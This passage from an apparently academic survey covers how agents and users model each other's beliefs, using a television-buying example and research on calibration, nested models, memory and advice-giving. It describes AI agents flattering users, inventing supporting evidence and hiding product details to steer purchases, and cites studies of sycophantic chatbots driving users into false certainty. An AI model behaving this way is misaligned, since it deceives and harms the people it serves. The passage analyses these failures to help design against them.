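The nesting of models has to end somewhere, and the lowest level is the literal listener, who does not model the speaker. Gmytrasiewicz first proposed that this listener take a weighted average of their own belief and the one in the message, and give the message more weight if listening proves useful. With a weight of one half, a buyer who puts the probability of 8K at 0.3 and hears "90% sure it's 8K" moves to 0.6 and buys.

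Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, have the listener count messages instead. If c(s, m) is the number of times message m has arrived in state s, and |M| is the number of possible messages, the listener estimates

P̂(m | s) = (c(s, m) + 1) ÷ (Σ c(s, m′) + |M|),

where the sum runs over all messages m′. With two possible messages and no experience, every estimate is one half, so the first message has no effect on the belief about the state. Suppose the buyer then learns the resolution of 20 sets. Ten were 8K, and the agent called all ten "8K". The other ten were not, and it called eight of them "8K". The estimates are now 11/12 and 9/12, and the next claim of "8K" raises the belief only from 0.3 to 0.34.

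This listener has learned to discount a pushy agent without knowing anything about sales commissions. But few people buy 20 televisions, and a buyer usually learns the resolution of only the sets they take home.

When the state stays hidden, the listener needs a joint belief over states and counts. In a small example, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz consider a speaker who is right always, half the time or never, with each type equally likely. The listener's belief about the state starts at 0.5, and the listener has a sensor that is right 85% of the time. If the sensor and the message agree, the belief rises to 0.85, the same as with the sensor alone. The message changes only the listener's opinion of the speaker, raising the probability that the speaker is always right from 0.33 to 0.57. In a new situation, with the belief back at 0.5, a message alone would now raise it to 0.73.

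Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that this kind of listener may be open to bait and switch. An agent could describe cheap televisions honestly for months and then lie about an expensive one. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) partly addresses this by treating an adviser's reliability as part of the hidden state and letting it change with a small probability at each step. In the paper's simulations, a software agent receives the advice.

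One test was RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover collects rocks. The software agent scored 21.6 without advice. With a poor adviser, it scored 23.6 whether it knew the adviser's reliability or had to learn it, but only 15.0 if it assumed the adviser was good. Treating a good adviser as a poor one lowered the score by only one point. In Tag, a chase game, trusting a poor adviser lowered the score by 1.7 points, and distrusting a good one lowered it by 1.1. These results give some support for starting out sceptical, although the difference between the two mistakes depends heavily on the task.

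Allowing for changes in an adviser's reliability can also lower the agent's score. When the adviser in Tag gave random advice and the agent could choose when to ask, an agent that assumed constant reliability soon stopped asking, with 0.33 requests per trial, and scored −11.3. One that allowed a 5% chance of change at each step asked 5.75 times per trial and scored −12.6. The results also don't show that this method would protect a customer from bait and switch, because these advisers make random errors, while an agent on commission errs when it profits from doing so.

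### When the user's belief is calibrated

If a user's beliefs are calibrated, then, for example, 34% of the sets they give a 0.34 probability of being 8K turn out to be 8K. Emmons and colleagues' Proposition 2.2 is the earlier result that knowing the game and the agent's policy is enough for calibrated beliefs. Their Proposition 2.3 extends this to a policy that changes between rounds, if the user knows the initial policy and how it changes.

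Both results hold even if the agent obscures what the user sees. Suppose an agent omits the resolution from the product page of every set that is not 8K and, by accident, from one in ten 8K pages. A user who knows this and sees no resolution should lower their belief that the set is 8K from 0.3 to 0.04. A user who thinks all the gaps are accidental would stay at 0.3.

Under Remark 2.5, a calibrated prior over the agent's policy is enough. Suppose 80% of shops have a careful agent, which says "8K" of 20% of the sets that are not 8K, and the remaining shops have a pushy agent, which says it of 80% of them. A user who knows these proportions, but not which kind of shop they are in, should assign probability 0.56 to a set being 8K after hearing "8K". The user should also raise the probability that the agent is pushy from 20% to 33%, since pushy agents make the claim more often.

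The figure of 0.56 is correct on average across shops, and the user buys. But in the pushy shops only 34% of the sets described as 8K are 8K, so those purchases still lose 0.33 each. A calibrated prior protects users as a group better than it protects a particular user from a particular agent. A user can also be calibrated without learning anything, by ignoring every claim and staying at 0.3.

Real users are unlikely to meet these conditions fully, not least because a company can replace the model at any time. They also learn slowly from experience. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares people's revised opinions of an AI's accuracy with the revisions that Bayes' rule prescribes. Across 3,430 updates, the slope was 0.52, so people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. If the evidence justified lowering an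 estimate from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would have stopped near 70%. An alternative calculation of the Bayesian benchmark gave a slope of 0.47.

A user's general suspicion of the agent may not help enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. Eugene Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and validate their opinions, but both continued to spiral.

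### Departures from Bayes' rule

People may also give a message too much or too little weight. A tempered update represents this with an exponent, w:

b′(s) ∝ P̂(m | s)ʷ × b(s).

Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule. A user with w = 0 ignores the message, and one with w above 1 overreacts to it. The table applies this departure from Bayes' rule and two others to buyers who each start with a belief of 0.3. All but the last buyer assume rates of 95% and 20%.

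| Buyer | Belief after "8K" | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.67 | Buys |
| Gives the message half weight (w = 0.5) | 0.48 | Leaves |
| Gives the message double weight (w = 2) | 0.91 | Buys |
| Follows Bayes' rule, then forgets for three days | 0.49 | Leaves |
| Takes the claim at face value | 1 | Buys |

Buying whenever the agent says "8K" earns an average of 0.145 per visit with the careful agent and loses an average of 0.275 with the pushy one. The half-weight buyer misses the gain, but also avoids the loss because underweighting the message happens to offset trusting the agent too much.

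The rise in belief to 0.48 is not enough to tell whether the buyer underweights evidence or gives the message full weight but assumes a false-claim rate of 44%. The buyer's response to the phone app could distinguish the two explanations, because a buyer who underweights all evidence would underweight the app's reading too.

The weight a user gives a message may also depend on whether it agrees with what they believe. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) analyses about 60,000 judgements on whether people in images were over 21. When participants put the probability that someone was over 21 above about 0.62, a recommendation of "over 21" barely changed their estimate on average. "Under 21" had similarly little effect when their estimate was below about 0.3. Recommendations that contradicted participants' estimates produced larger changes.

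The AI was right in 76% of these judgements. If it was equally accurate for both age groups and its errors were unrelated to the participants' own, someone who started at 0.65 and received "over 21" should have moved to about 0.85. Participants with a high opinion of the AI stopped reacting to agreement at a confidence of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the rest, so distrust of the AI seems a poor explanation for the lack of movement.

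Forgetting moves a belief back towards its starting point. The buyer in the table loses a fifth of the remaining change each day, so their belief falls from 0.67 to 0.54 after two days and to 0.49 after three. A helpful agent could repeat its advice in time if it could infer how quickly the user forgets. Forgetting the source's track record may be worse. A buyer who remembers that the agent said "8K", but not that its last two claims were false, will give the claim too much weight.

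A buyer who takes claims at face value assumes that the agent says "8K" only about 8K sets. One such claim raises the buyer's belief that the set is 8K to 1, and Bayes' rule can't lower it, whatever the phone app reports later. Emmons and colleagues define a milder form of this error. A user "observes naively" if their policy would be a best response to some agent that never interferes with observations. Their example is a person who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer and acts as though the temperature is 37. By this definition, a naive user can allow for an inaccurate thermometer, but not for an agent that has tampered with it.

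### Repeated agreement as evidence

A sycophantic agent's messages depend on what the user has just said. Suppose the buyer says, "I think this one is 8K," and the agent agrees automatically 60% of the time and otherwise reports the table correctly. It then agrees whenever the set is 8K and 60% of the time when it isn't, so its agreement should raise the buyer's belief only from 0.3 to 0.42. The buyer should leave whether or not the agent agrees, so the conversation doesn't help them decide.

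The buyer would do better to guess "not 8K". The agent then contradicts them only if the set is 8K. These contradictions occur in 12% of visits, and buying after them earns an average of 0.12 per visit. Asking without guessing would be worth the full 0.3 if the agent reported the table. With this agent, it makes sense to react more strongly to disagreement than to agreement, as the participants who judged ages did. Reacting this way wastes information if the adviser has not heard the user's opinion first.

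A user who does not allow for sycophancy can become certain without learning anything. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this for a user who chooses a hypothesis h* at random, in proportion to their belief in it, and tells the agent. The agent replies with an example d drawn from p(d | h*), as though h* were true. The user treats the example as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule. Averaged over the possible choices and examples, the new belief in any hypothesis h is

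Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) ÷ Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′)] × Σ_h* p(d | h*) p(h*) = p(h).

The last sum equals the denominator, so they cancel, and the average belief is the same as before the conversation. Individual beliefs do change, because each example makes the user more likely to choose the same hypothesis again. If 100 buyers start with a belief of 0.3 that the set is 8K and hear only evidence that fits their latest guess, about 30 will end up sure that it is 8K and about 70 sure that it is not, whatever its actual resolution.

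Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which participants try to find the rule behind a sequence of numbers. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the later sequences and was given different instructions for each group.

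| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Present random even sequences from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Choose sequences that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Choose sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the task, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

The chatbot's default behaviour also raised confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic instructions did. But the difference between evidence that fitted the guess and evidence that contradicted it was not statistically significant. Random sequences, chosen without regard to the guess, did better than deliberate contradiction and seem to have helped most. The comparison of confidence is less reliable because more people dropped out of the random group before the final confidence rating (16.1%, compared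 with 1.8% in the group whose sequences fitted their guesses). GPT-5.1 is also no longer a current model, so the default result may have changed.

Chandra and colleagues simulate longer conversations. Their user starts by giving each of two possible answers a 50% chance. In each round, the user states an opinion chosen at random according to their current belief. The agent draws two pieces of evidence, each of which favours the truth with probability 0.6. With probability π, it gives the reply that best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user updates as though π were zero.

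Each reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 towards one answer or the other, so the user becomes 99% sure of the false answer once it has received twelve more favourable replies than the true one. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With π = 0, users almost never reached 99% confidence in the false answer. The share who did was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reached 50% at π = 1. An agent that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users at every value of π.

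The feedback does not need constant flattery. A user already convinced of the false answer receives support for it in a fraction π + 0.4(1 − π) of replies, which exceeds half when π is above one sixth. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that puts π at 50% to 70% for leading models. They chose the other settings arbitrarily, and real conversations are richer, so the simulated rates are not forecasts for real users.

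They also tested two remedies. Restricting the agent to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the agent could still choose which truths to mention. Making the user aware of possible sycophancy, so that the user estimated π and the answer together, also helped, but a sycophantic agent still made false certainty more likely than an impartial one did.

This is compatible with the calibration results of Emmons and colleagues, since a calibrated user who is 99% sure will still be wrong one time in a hundred. Suppose the user starts at 50% and has a correct prior over the agents they might meet. The likelihood ratio in favour of the false answer then has an expected value of 1 after every round, so it has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99. Averaged over those agents, sycophancy therefore cannot raise the risk of 99% confidence in the false answer above about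 1%. This limit does not apply to a user who assumes the agent is impartial.

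## Estimating what the user believes

An agent that can read the specification table knows whether a television is 8K, but not whether the buyer thinks it is. The agent has to infer the buyer's belief from what they have had a chance to see, what they ask and what they do.

### A question about the price

Suppose a television is not 8K, but a sign in the shop says it is. The agent knows the truth and expects one buyer in five to have read the sign. Buyers who have read it put the probability of 8K at 0.9, and the rest put it at 0.3. Before the buyer says anything, the agent's nested belief is therefore a 20% chance that the buyer's probability is 0.9 and an 80% chance that it is 0.3.

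The buyer then asks about the price rather than the resolution. To use this as evidence, the agent needs a model of how buyers choose their questions. A buyer whose belief is 0.3 would leave without knowing the resolution, so learning it is worth 0.3 to them. A buyer whose belief is 0.9 already expects 0.8 from buying and would average 0.9 if they knew the resolution, so learning it is worth only 0.1. Suppose knowing the price is worth 0.3 to a buyer who is ready to buy and nothing to one who is not. A Boltzmann-rational buyer with β = 5 then asks about the price 73% of the time at a belief of 0.9 and 18% of the time at 0.3.

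Bayes' rule gives 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.146 for the first kind of buyer and 0.8 × 0.182 = 0.146 for the second. The chance that the sign has misled this buyer has risen from 20% to 50%.

The average of the two possible beliefs is now 0.6, but no buyer holds that belief. An agent that stored only the average would expect every such buyer to purchase the set, but half of them would leave.

The calculation assumed that the buyer needs 8K. Suppose instead that half of all buyers are happy with any set. These buyers ask about the price 82% of the time because the resolution is worth nothing to them. A question about the price then raises the probability that the buyer is happy with any set from 50% to 74%, but it raises the probability that the buyer needs 8K and wrongly expects to get it only from 10% to 13%. The agent therefore has to estimate beliefs and preferences together to interpret the question.

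The agent's answer then changes the belief it is trying to estimate. Suppose it truthfully says that the set costs $1,500, and the buyer thinks that 60% of 8K sets and 20% of other sets cost that much. If the buyer needs 8K and had put the probability that this set is 8K at 0.3, that probability rises to 0.56, which is high enough for them to buy. An agent that tracked only the television would miss this change, since nobody has mentioned the resolution.

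### Models of the other party

Interactive POMDPs combine both parts of this reasoning in one update. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi replace the state with an interactive state, which pairs a state of the world with a model of the other party. The simplest models don't include the other party's beliefs. In one, the other party takes every action with equal probability, and another estimates how often they take each action by counting. An intentional model instead includes the other party's belief and reward function, and treats them as choosing rationally.

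If the agent knows everything about the user except their belief, bᵁ, the update has the form

b′(s′, bᵁ′) ∝ Σ b(s, bᵁ) × P(aᵁ | bᵁ) × T(s′ | s, a) × Oᴬ(oᴬ | s′, a) × Oᵁ(oᵁ | s′, a) × P(bᵁ′ | bᵁ, aᵁ, oᵁ).

Here a stands for the actions of both the agent and the user, and the sum runs over the earlier state, the user's earlier belief, the user's action and the user's observation. P(aᵁ | bᵁ) gives the 73% and 18% from the price question. T and Oᴬ predict and correct the estimate of the world's state, as in an ordinary belief update. The last two factors predict what the user will observe and how it will change their belief, as hearing "$1,500" changed it in the example.

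Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume strict rationality, so P(aᵁ | bᵁ) is zero for any action that is not optimal. In the television example, a buyer whose belief is 0.3 would never ask about the price first. If all buyers needed 8K, the agent would be certain after hearing that question that the buyer had read the sign. The Boltzmann rule is safer here because real buyers sometimes ask questions for no good reason.

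The framework also assumes that neither side can observe the other's model or change it directly. The agent can influence the user's belief only through what the user observes, which rules out what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call "mind control".

The tiger game shows what goes wrong when a model treats the other party as noise. If either player opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random. A single-player model can represent the partner as a fixed 10% chance per turn that each door opens. Growls are then less informative, because the tiger may have moved between them, and the player can't learn anything about the partner however long they play together. In the interactive version, the player also hears doors creak, with 90% accuracy. Since a partner opens a door only when confident about where the tiger is, a creak is evidence of what the partner believed.

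### How deep the nesting should go

If the user and the agent model each other without end, computers can only approximate the belief update. So Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models from the bottom up and stop at a chosen level. A level-0 reasoner has beliefs only about the world. A level-1 reasoner also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other party, and each further level adds one more layer.

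If the modeller allows at most M models at each level, solving a level-l problem is equivalent to solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. The last column of the table assumes ten models.

| Level | What it adds in the television example | POMDPs to solve, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A buyer who thinks about the set and treats the agent's behaviour as noise | 1 |
| 1 | An agent that works out that the buyer has probably read the sign | 10 |
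| 2 | A buyer who suspects that the agent has fitted its reply to what they already believe | 100 |
| 3 | An agent that anticipates this suspicion and offers to show the table | 1,000 |

Each extra level multiplies the work by ten, but the problem stays in the same general class of difficulty as an ordinary POMDP. Value iteration, the standard solution method, still reduces its error by at least the factor γ in each round.

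No finite level of nested modelling is completely safe, since the other party may reason one level deeper. A perfect reasoner would have to model the other party's model of itself, an obstacle that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Level 1 is probably enough in most cases for an agent that only has to correct misunderstandings, since it can represent a buyer who is wrong about the set. Higher levels matter more when one side has a reason to mislead or suspect the other.

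### What the user has had a chance to see

A simpler approach is to estimate the user's beliefs only from what they could have observed, without modelling their reasoning. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, tested this in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot cook soup together. The robot keeps a record of where everything is, but updates its estimate of the user's belief only when a change happens within the user's field of view, which in this study is a half-circle four squares deep. In that estimate, anything outside the field of view stays as the user last saw it.

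The game paused every 30 seconds for the player to answer two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. Kolb and Feigh recruited 42 people and kept the 30 who met a minimum standard of play. They replayed the recorded games and compared the answers the robot predicted with those the players gave.

When the robot could see the whole kitchen, its predictions matched the players' answers 55% to 75% of the time on average. Assuming that players knew the true state of the kitchen would have worked almost as well, because they quickly saw most of the changes that mattered to the questions. Most disagreements seem to have come from things that players saw and then misunderstood or forgot, which a model of what players can see can't represent.

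Kolb and Feigh also expected the predictions to get much worse when the robot's own view was restricted. They found no significant drop in accuracy across 14 levels of visibility, though a study of 30 people could easily miss a small one. Individual errors in the robot's record did carry over into its estimate of what the player believed. In one scene, a player put down a plate where the robot couldn't see it, so the robot still recorded the player as holding the plate and estimated that the player believed this too.

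A shopping agent can apply the same filter to a product page by recording which sections the buyer has opened. But a buyer who has opened the specifications may not have read the line about resolution, or may forget it by the next day.

### What the user has forgotten

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting directly. At each step, every remembered sighting of an important object has a probability θ of being replaced by a blank, and the user correctly infers a belief from whatever remains. If a television buyer forgets the phone app's report, their belief drops from 0.71 back to 0.3 in one step rather than fading gradually.

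Zhu and colleagues trained simulated users to act well in a T-shaped maze, given their own memory limits. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top has the reward, so the user has to look at the object and remember it on the way up. With θ = 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, it has only a 22% chance of remembering a single look after three steps, so it stays and looks more than once. With θ = 0.7, it sometimes turns back to check again, and with θ = 1 it guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see no reason for the extra looks.

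The agent watches the user's actions and has to infer both θ, which stays fixed, and the current contents of the user's memory, which keep changing. One action can be evidence about both. Suppose an agent has told a buyer that a set is not 8K, and the buyer has either a 20% or an 80% chance of forgetting this by the next message, with both rates equally likely. A buyer who remembers asks about the resolution again 10% of the time, and one who has forgotten asks 90% of the time. If the buyer asks again, the probability that the forgetting rate is 80% rises from 50% to 74%, and the probability that the buyer has forgotten rises from 50% to 90%.

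The maze has too many possible memories for this calculation, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. It keeps a set of candidate values of θ and, for each one, a set of possible memories. After every step, it decays each memory at its candidate rate, computes the belief that memory would produce, and calculates how likely a user with that belief was to take the observed action. It then gives more weight to candidates that made the action likely. Exact inference becomes impractical within a few steps because the computation it requires grows faster than exponentially with the length of the history. The filter's computation per update grows only in proportion to that length.

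The average error in θ fell by 90% after 45 steps and reached 0.0087 after 100, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for some time, because users with these two rates often behave alike.

These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The study used the same model to generate and interpret the behaviour of simulated users, and it gave the filter the rules of the maze. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. Both error measures concern θ, so they don't directly show how accurately the filter tracked the user's belief from moment to moment.

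### When the user follows advice

An agent that gives advice has a further problem, because it changes the behaviour it wants to learn from. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a user who accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows their own policy, π. If the agent suggests â, it should expect action a with probability

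α × 1[a = â] + (1 − α) × π(a | s),

where 1[a = â] is 1 if the user does what the agent suggested and 0 otherwise. Their "belief assistant" uses this formula to update a belief about α and about the user's policy. It does not estimate what the user believes about the world. An agent could combine the two by deriving π from a belief, but the evidence is then easy to misread.

Suppose an agent advises a buyer to leave, and the buyer leaves. The buyer could be a sceptic who has a belief of 0.3 and follows 20% of advice. With β = 5, the sceptic would leave 88% of the time without advice, and so leaves 90% of the time with it. The buyer could also be a trusting one who has a belief of 0.9 and follows 90% of advice. This buyer would leave 2% of the time without advice and 90% of the time with it. The agent therefore learns almost nothing from the response about which kind of buyer it is advising,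 whereas a choice made before any advice would have distinguished them well.

The estimate of α matters because good advice can do harm when the user follows only part of it. In an example from Dieckow and Murena, going left earns a safe 0.5, while going right leads to a second choice between +1 and −1. Without advice, an inexperienced user goes left. The best plan is to go right and then pick +1, but a user who reaches the second choice and ignores the advice there picks at random. Recommending the best plan earns an average of (1 − α)/2 + α², which is more than 0.5 only if α is above one half, and is 0.44 at α = 0.25.

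In a small grid world built with strong obstacles for the user, the belief assistant did as well as an assistant that knew the user's parameters when α was 0.3 or lower, and significantly better than one that always suggested the best action for the task. Overestimating how often the user would accept advice was the most damaging mistake. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested the method with people or on a realistic task.

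### Beliefs with too many states to list

The examples so far used two or three possible beliefs. In the marketplace of Liang and colleagues, listing every possibility is impractical even for the televisions alone, and an agent that models the buyer also needs a distribution over the buyer's possible beliefs.

A factored belief stores one small distribution per feature, as in the work of Chitnis and colleagues, and needs only 72 numbers for three such televisions. When a message arrives about one feature, the agent applies Bayes' rule to that feature's three probabilities and leaves the others unchanged. This makes the estimate inaccurate when the user thinks the features are related. When the buyer heard "$1,500", their belief about the resolution rose from 0.3 to 0.56, but a factored estimate would have stayed at 0.3.

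A particle filter stores a sample of complete possibilities, so it preserves such links. To update it, the agent moves each particle forward with the transition function, multiplies its weight by the probability of the new observation and rescales the weights. Most versions then copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights. The filter typically fails when no particle matches the truth. If 2% of buyers hold some unusual belief, a random sample of 100 particles has a 13% chance of leaving it out, and reweighting can't add it. More particles help, but a nested filter needs a set of memories or beliefs for every candidate user, which multiplies the computation.

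Another option is to train a neural network to compress the history into a fixed-length list of numbers. The usual choice is a recurrent network, which updates the list after every observation. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange et al., 2023) points out that recurrent networks can discard information that a later decision needs, and that common training techniques do not guarantee they will keep it. Its method first learns a smaller, latent model of the environment, with its own states, transitions and observations. The exact belief update in that model has the same prediction and correction steps as in any POMDP. A second network learns to imitate this update. Training reduces the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, between the network's output and the exact belief.

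Avalos and colleagues prove that the resulting beliefs are good enough for learning the value of actions if the latent model is accurate. To learn that model, they assume access to the true state during training but not afterwards. A simulator can provide a robot's position, but for an agent that estimates beliefs, the true state includes what the user thinks, which is available only for simulated customers. Developers could ask real people what they think, as Kolb and Feigh did, but the answers would be occasional and imprecise. A network trained only on simulated customers may learn a summary that leaves out whatever makes real customers different.

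A language model can also keep its estimate as a written note, such as "the customer probably thinks this TV is 8K", and rewrite the note after each message. This requires no predefined list of states, so the note can record a misunderstanding that no designer foresaw. But nothing ensures that the new wording correctly combines the old probability with the strength of the new evidence. After a few rewrites, the note could become "the customer wants this 8K TV", which states the customer's mistake as a fact. Recording the facts separately from the user's beliefs would make this error easier to notice.

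### What language models do with uncertain states

Kolb and Feigh also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict the players' answers in the kitchen game. It did slightly better than their handwritten rules when the robot saw everything, though the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). It did about as well as the rules when the robot's view was limited. GPT-4 received the robot's finished estimate of what the player knew and only had to reason from it, not follow the game. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model can maintain such an estimate through a long conversation, and GPT-4 is also several generations old.

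Having the right information in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model will use it. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) used the telephone-support tasks of τ²-Bench, where the hidden state is the set of faults on a customer's phone. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weights model, solved 31 of 114 tasks by itself and 69 with a checklist of what to ask and in what order. Qwen and a separate program together solved 102. The program tracked the checks and sent the next message whenever the state determined it, and Qwen handled the other turns. These results concern the state of the phone and a fixed order of checks, but an agent could similarly fail to use its notes about a customer's beliefs.

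Vatsa and Eiers measured how much it helps to track a belief more exactly, using a simulated world with 46 reachable states. In it, a coding agent has to finish a task with some hidden variables, and each move takes minutes of work. Because the probabilities are known, they could calculate the expected minutes of work for every way of choosing moves.

| How the agent chooses its moves | Expected minutes per task |
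|---|---|
| A language model decides quickly | 32.96 |
| A language model reasons first about what each move would reveal | 32.21 |
| A solved table based only on what is visible | 29.94 |
| A program that tracks a belief about the hidden variables | 27.9 |
| A program that acts as if the most likely hidden state were certain | 238.8 |
| A program that knows the hidden state | 18.82 |

The belief tracker saves about four minutes compared with the language model that reasons first. About two of those minutes come from using the visible information to choose better moves, and about two from tracking the belief. Knowing the hidden state would save another nine minutes, but no available move reveals the rest of it.

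The program with the worst result kept a probability for each possible state but acted as if the most likely one were certain. Vatsa and Eiers report that it gets stuck in loops. This is likely because it has no reason to check a guess it treats as certain. In the television example, such an agent would treat a buyer who is 51% likely to be at 0.3 as certainly at 0.3, and would never ask whether they had seen the sign.

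The language model was much better at estimating probabilities than at acting on them. A table solved with its estimates scored 29.94 minutes, the same as one solved with the true values. However, Anthropic's Claude both wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, and played the language model, so the accurate estimates may partly reflect shared assumptions. The reasoned choices came from an older version, Claude Opus 5, so the gap may be smaller for a current model. Vatsa and Eiers add that the list of states was designed to be sufficient, which no one can count on in a real conversation. The hidden variables also belong to a coding task, and a person's beliefs may be harder to track.

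Some real data support the warning against relying on the most likely state. Vatsa and Eiers applied the same methods to failed software tests at Mozilla, where each failure is either a real fault or a random glitch. On the 169 failures with complete records, acting on the more likely explanation cost $32.79 per failure, compared with $14.16 for a method that planned with the full belief. A simple rule, rerunning the test once and then passing it to a person, cost $13.23, but the difference from the planning method was not statistically significant.

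## Choosing what the agent tells or shows the user

An agent that estimates the user's belief can predict how each possible message would change that belief. It can then plan its messages as it plans its other actions, and what it says will depend on its reward.

### Planning over the user's belief

Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, describe a search-and-rescue robot whose human operator cannot see the site. In the same researchers' work on factored beliefs, the human informed the robot, but here the robot informs the human. At each step, it chooses an action and a fact to report, or reports nothing. It sends the fact, i, together with p, the probability it assigns to i. The human's belief, bᵁ, then changes by Jeffrey's rule:

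bᵁ′(s) = bᵁ(s) × p ÷ bᵁ(i) if i is true in state s, and

bᵁ′(s) = bᵁ(s) × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − bᵁ(i)) if i is false in s.

The user trusts the agent completely, adopting its probability for i and rescaling the rest of their belief to fit. Suppose a television buyer puts the probability of 8K at 0.3 and thinks that 60% of 8K sets and 20% of other sets cost $1,500. If the agent reports "8K, 95%", the buyer's probability of 8K becomes 0.95, and their probability that the set costs $1,500 rises from 0.32 to 0.58.

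Chitnis and colleagues assume that the robot knows the human's initial belief and how the human updates it, and that only the robot's reports change it. The robot can therefore calculate the human's belief instead of estimating it. They suggest relaxing these assumptions by letting the robot ask about parts of the belief and treat the rest as hidden, but they do not test this.

The robot considers only the ways of doing its own task as well as possible, and among these it looks for the one whose reports earn the highest total score from the human. So it will not make even one extra move to find out something the human would like to know.

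The score depends on how much a report reduces the weighted entropy of the human's belief,

S_w(b) = −Σ wᵢ bᵢ log bᵢ.

Without the weights, this is ordinary entropy. The weight wᵢ represents how much the human cares about possibility i. A function f, which the human also chooses, turns the reduction into a score.

In one example, the robot has to identify an object of one of four equally likely types, with weights of 10, 5, 1 and 1, so the weighted entropy starts at 5.9. The robot rules out the third type, then the first, and then finds that the object is of the second type. Reporting that the object is not of the third type would reduce the entropy by only 0.03. The human penalises any report that reduces it by less than 1, so the robot stays silent. Reporting that the object is not of the first type would reduce the entropy by 3.3, and naming the type would then remove the remaining 2.6.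 If f is a logarithm, two reports earn about 2.1 and a single final report earns 1.8, so the robot reports twice. If f squares the reduction, two reports earn about 18 and a single final report earns about 35, so the robot waits until it knows the type.

Because the human cannot affect the site, the robot can plan its actions first and its reports afterwards. Chitnis and colleagues prove that this produces an optimal plan, but the proof seems to need one more condition. The algorithm chooses how the robot will act before it considers the reports, so if two routes are equally good for the task, it could choose the one that gives the robot less to report.

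Exact planning is still too slow, so in practice the robot assumes that each action will have its most likely result. This gives a single sequence of actions and robot beliefs. The robot then builds a graph in which each node is a possible human belief at a given step, and each edge is a report with its score. The path with the highest total score is the reporting plan. If something unexpected happens, the robot plans again.

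Chitnis and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials with five objects on a four-by-four grid. The robot made 0.32 reports per step when the score was the logarithm of the reduction in weighted entropy, 0.25 when it equalled the reduction, and 0.20 when it was the square. Planning took about six seconds on this grid and about 24 seconds on a six-by-six grid. In other runs, the robot learned the human's preferences from noisy scores by sometimes reporting facts at random, and it adapted when the weights changed during training. A formula produced these scores, so the experiments did not test whether weighted entropy matches what people want to hear.

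Reduction in the entropy of the user's belief would be a poor score for a shopping agent. Suppose a buyer is 95% sure that a TV is 8K, and the agent thinks the probability is only 50%. Telling the buyer this would raise the entropy of their belief from 0.29 to 1 bit, so the agent would score higher by leaving them overconfident. A false report made with certainty would also reduce entropy as much as a true one. The robot is honest only because, in the model, it has to send its own probability. Buyers also act on what they hear, so the agent cannot plan its own task first and its messages afterwards.

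### Rewarding the agent for what an observer believes

An observer-aware Markov decision process makes the agent's reward depend directly on someone else's belief. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, define it by the tuple

⟨S, A, T, γ, s₀, Θ, B, R⟩.

Here s₀ is the starting state and Θ is a set of possible agent types, such as agents with different goals. B gives the observer's belief about the type after each history of states and actions. The reward is a weighted average of a task reward and a reward for the observer's belief. In a POMDP, by contrast, the reward depends on the true state.

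The observer assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational and uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its actions. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, the agent could be heading for any of five goals, and a move to the north-east makes two of them less likely. The agent can also send messages about its goal, such as "green" or "square". The observer assumes that the agent sends a correct message with some probability, an incorrect one with a smaller probability, and otherwise nothing.

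Actions and messages work well together in this maze. The agent's route first makes goals B and D unlikely. The agent then sends "green", which makes E unlikely, and "square", which makes A unlikely, so the observer concludes that the agent is heading for C. If the agent had sent "green" at the start, the observer would still have considered D a likely goal.

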